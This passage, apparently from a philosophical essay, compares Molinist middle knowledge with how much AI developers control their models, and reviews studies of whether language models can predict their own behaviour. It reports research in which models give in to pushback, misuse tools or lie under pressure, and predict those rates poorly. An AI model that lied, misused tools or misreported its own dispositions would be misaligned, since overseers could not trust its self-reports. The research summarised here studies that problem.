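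But developers have much less control than Báñez's God. Ravfogel and colleagues tested a technique for editing a single fact in a model's weights, in this case to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences in which the original model put the museum in Paris, inferred the sampling noise behind each one, and computed what the edited model would have written with the same noise. Only 54.6 percent of the new sentences put the Louvre in Rome, and the rest still put it in Paris. The edit also caused unintended changes. For example, one original sentence said that Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308, while the new version said that Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108.

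Ordinary training is even less precise. Developers choose the data, the rewards and the code, but not the model that results, and they often learn how it behaves only by testing it. For example, it may be true that if they had used a certain set of data, code and seed, the resulting model would have refused the prompt. They can decide whether to run that training, but not whether this counterfactual is true. Developers who train five models with different seeds and release the one that behaves best are somewhat like Molina's God, who chooses among the worlds that the counterfactuals leave open to him.

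The resemblance is limited. If the training is deterministic, its result follows from the data, the code and the seed as a sum follows from the numbers added. The conditional is then not contingent in the way Molina requires, and knowing it would be more like natural knowledge than middle knowledge. The developers also learn the result after training, too late to guide their decision to train the model, though it can guide their decision to release it.

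Training is not always deterministic. Thinking Machines mentions a common operation, used in training but not in answering prompts, that can add numbers in whatever order the processors finish. The same data, code and seed might therefore give slightly different weights. If the order depends on physical details of the hardware that were already fixed, those details are also part of the ground. If the order is truly a matter of chance, then the claim that an unperformed training run would have produced a particular model faces the same objection as Molina's claims about people, and the objection is no easier to answer for an artificial agent.

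Molinists also say that a true counterfactual leaves the official free because nothing in her situation causes her to take the money. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model run at temperature zero or with a fixed seed, because its weights and sampler cause its answer as well as entail it. Any freedom such a model has must therefore be compatible with determinism.

### Whether a model can predict itself

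Even if a model's weights settle what it would output, the model may be unable to predict it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking models about hypothetical prompts, such as whether their answer to a certain question would favour short-term or long-term gains, or what its second character would be. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave each model the actual prompt in a separate conversation, at temperature zero, and compared its answer with its prediction.

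At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. On kinds of prompt not seen in this training, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

A model that predicts its own answers well could just have learned patterns from its training examples. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same facts about the first. GPT-4o, the more capable model, was 17 percentage points worse at predicting Llama 70B than Llama was at predicting itself. In another experiment, they trained a model further to change its behaviour, without including any questions about itself, and its predictions about itself changed to match. But the method failed when the answer was long, such as a story, and the training did not help with other tasks that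 involve self-knowledge.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own answer by running part of the calculation it would perform if it received the prompt, then reporting a property of the result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a different explanation, that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. The researchers who proposed this explanation found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what similarity would explain. Under either explanation, a model can sometimes predict itself well without being aware of how it reaches its answers.

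Later results conflict on whether models have special access to themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families do, even when those models are stronger. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports on two small models trained to judge claims about how their answers would change if the prompt changed. Both improved substantially, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model predicted them after training on the same facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models are no better at predicting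 their own sampling temperature than that of other models.

The least encouraging results concern the behaviour people would most like to predict. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine tests of whether, for example, a model gives in when a user pushes back, misuses a tool or lies under pressure. They measured how often each model did these things and asked it to predict the rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It rose to 0.24 when they showed the model the exact test items, but it was 0.28 when they asked the model about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about itself. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did, and the largest models showed no clear improvement in this respect.

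These findings are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. A model that can predict the second character of a short answer may still fail to predict how often it will lie, because that depends on many steps and situations. For such questions, running the model gives much better evidence than asking it to predict its behavior.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about their behaviour, but the training changed that behaviour. Developers who train a model this way to report its dispositions therefore have to measure its behaviour again afterwards.
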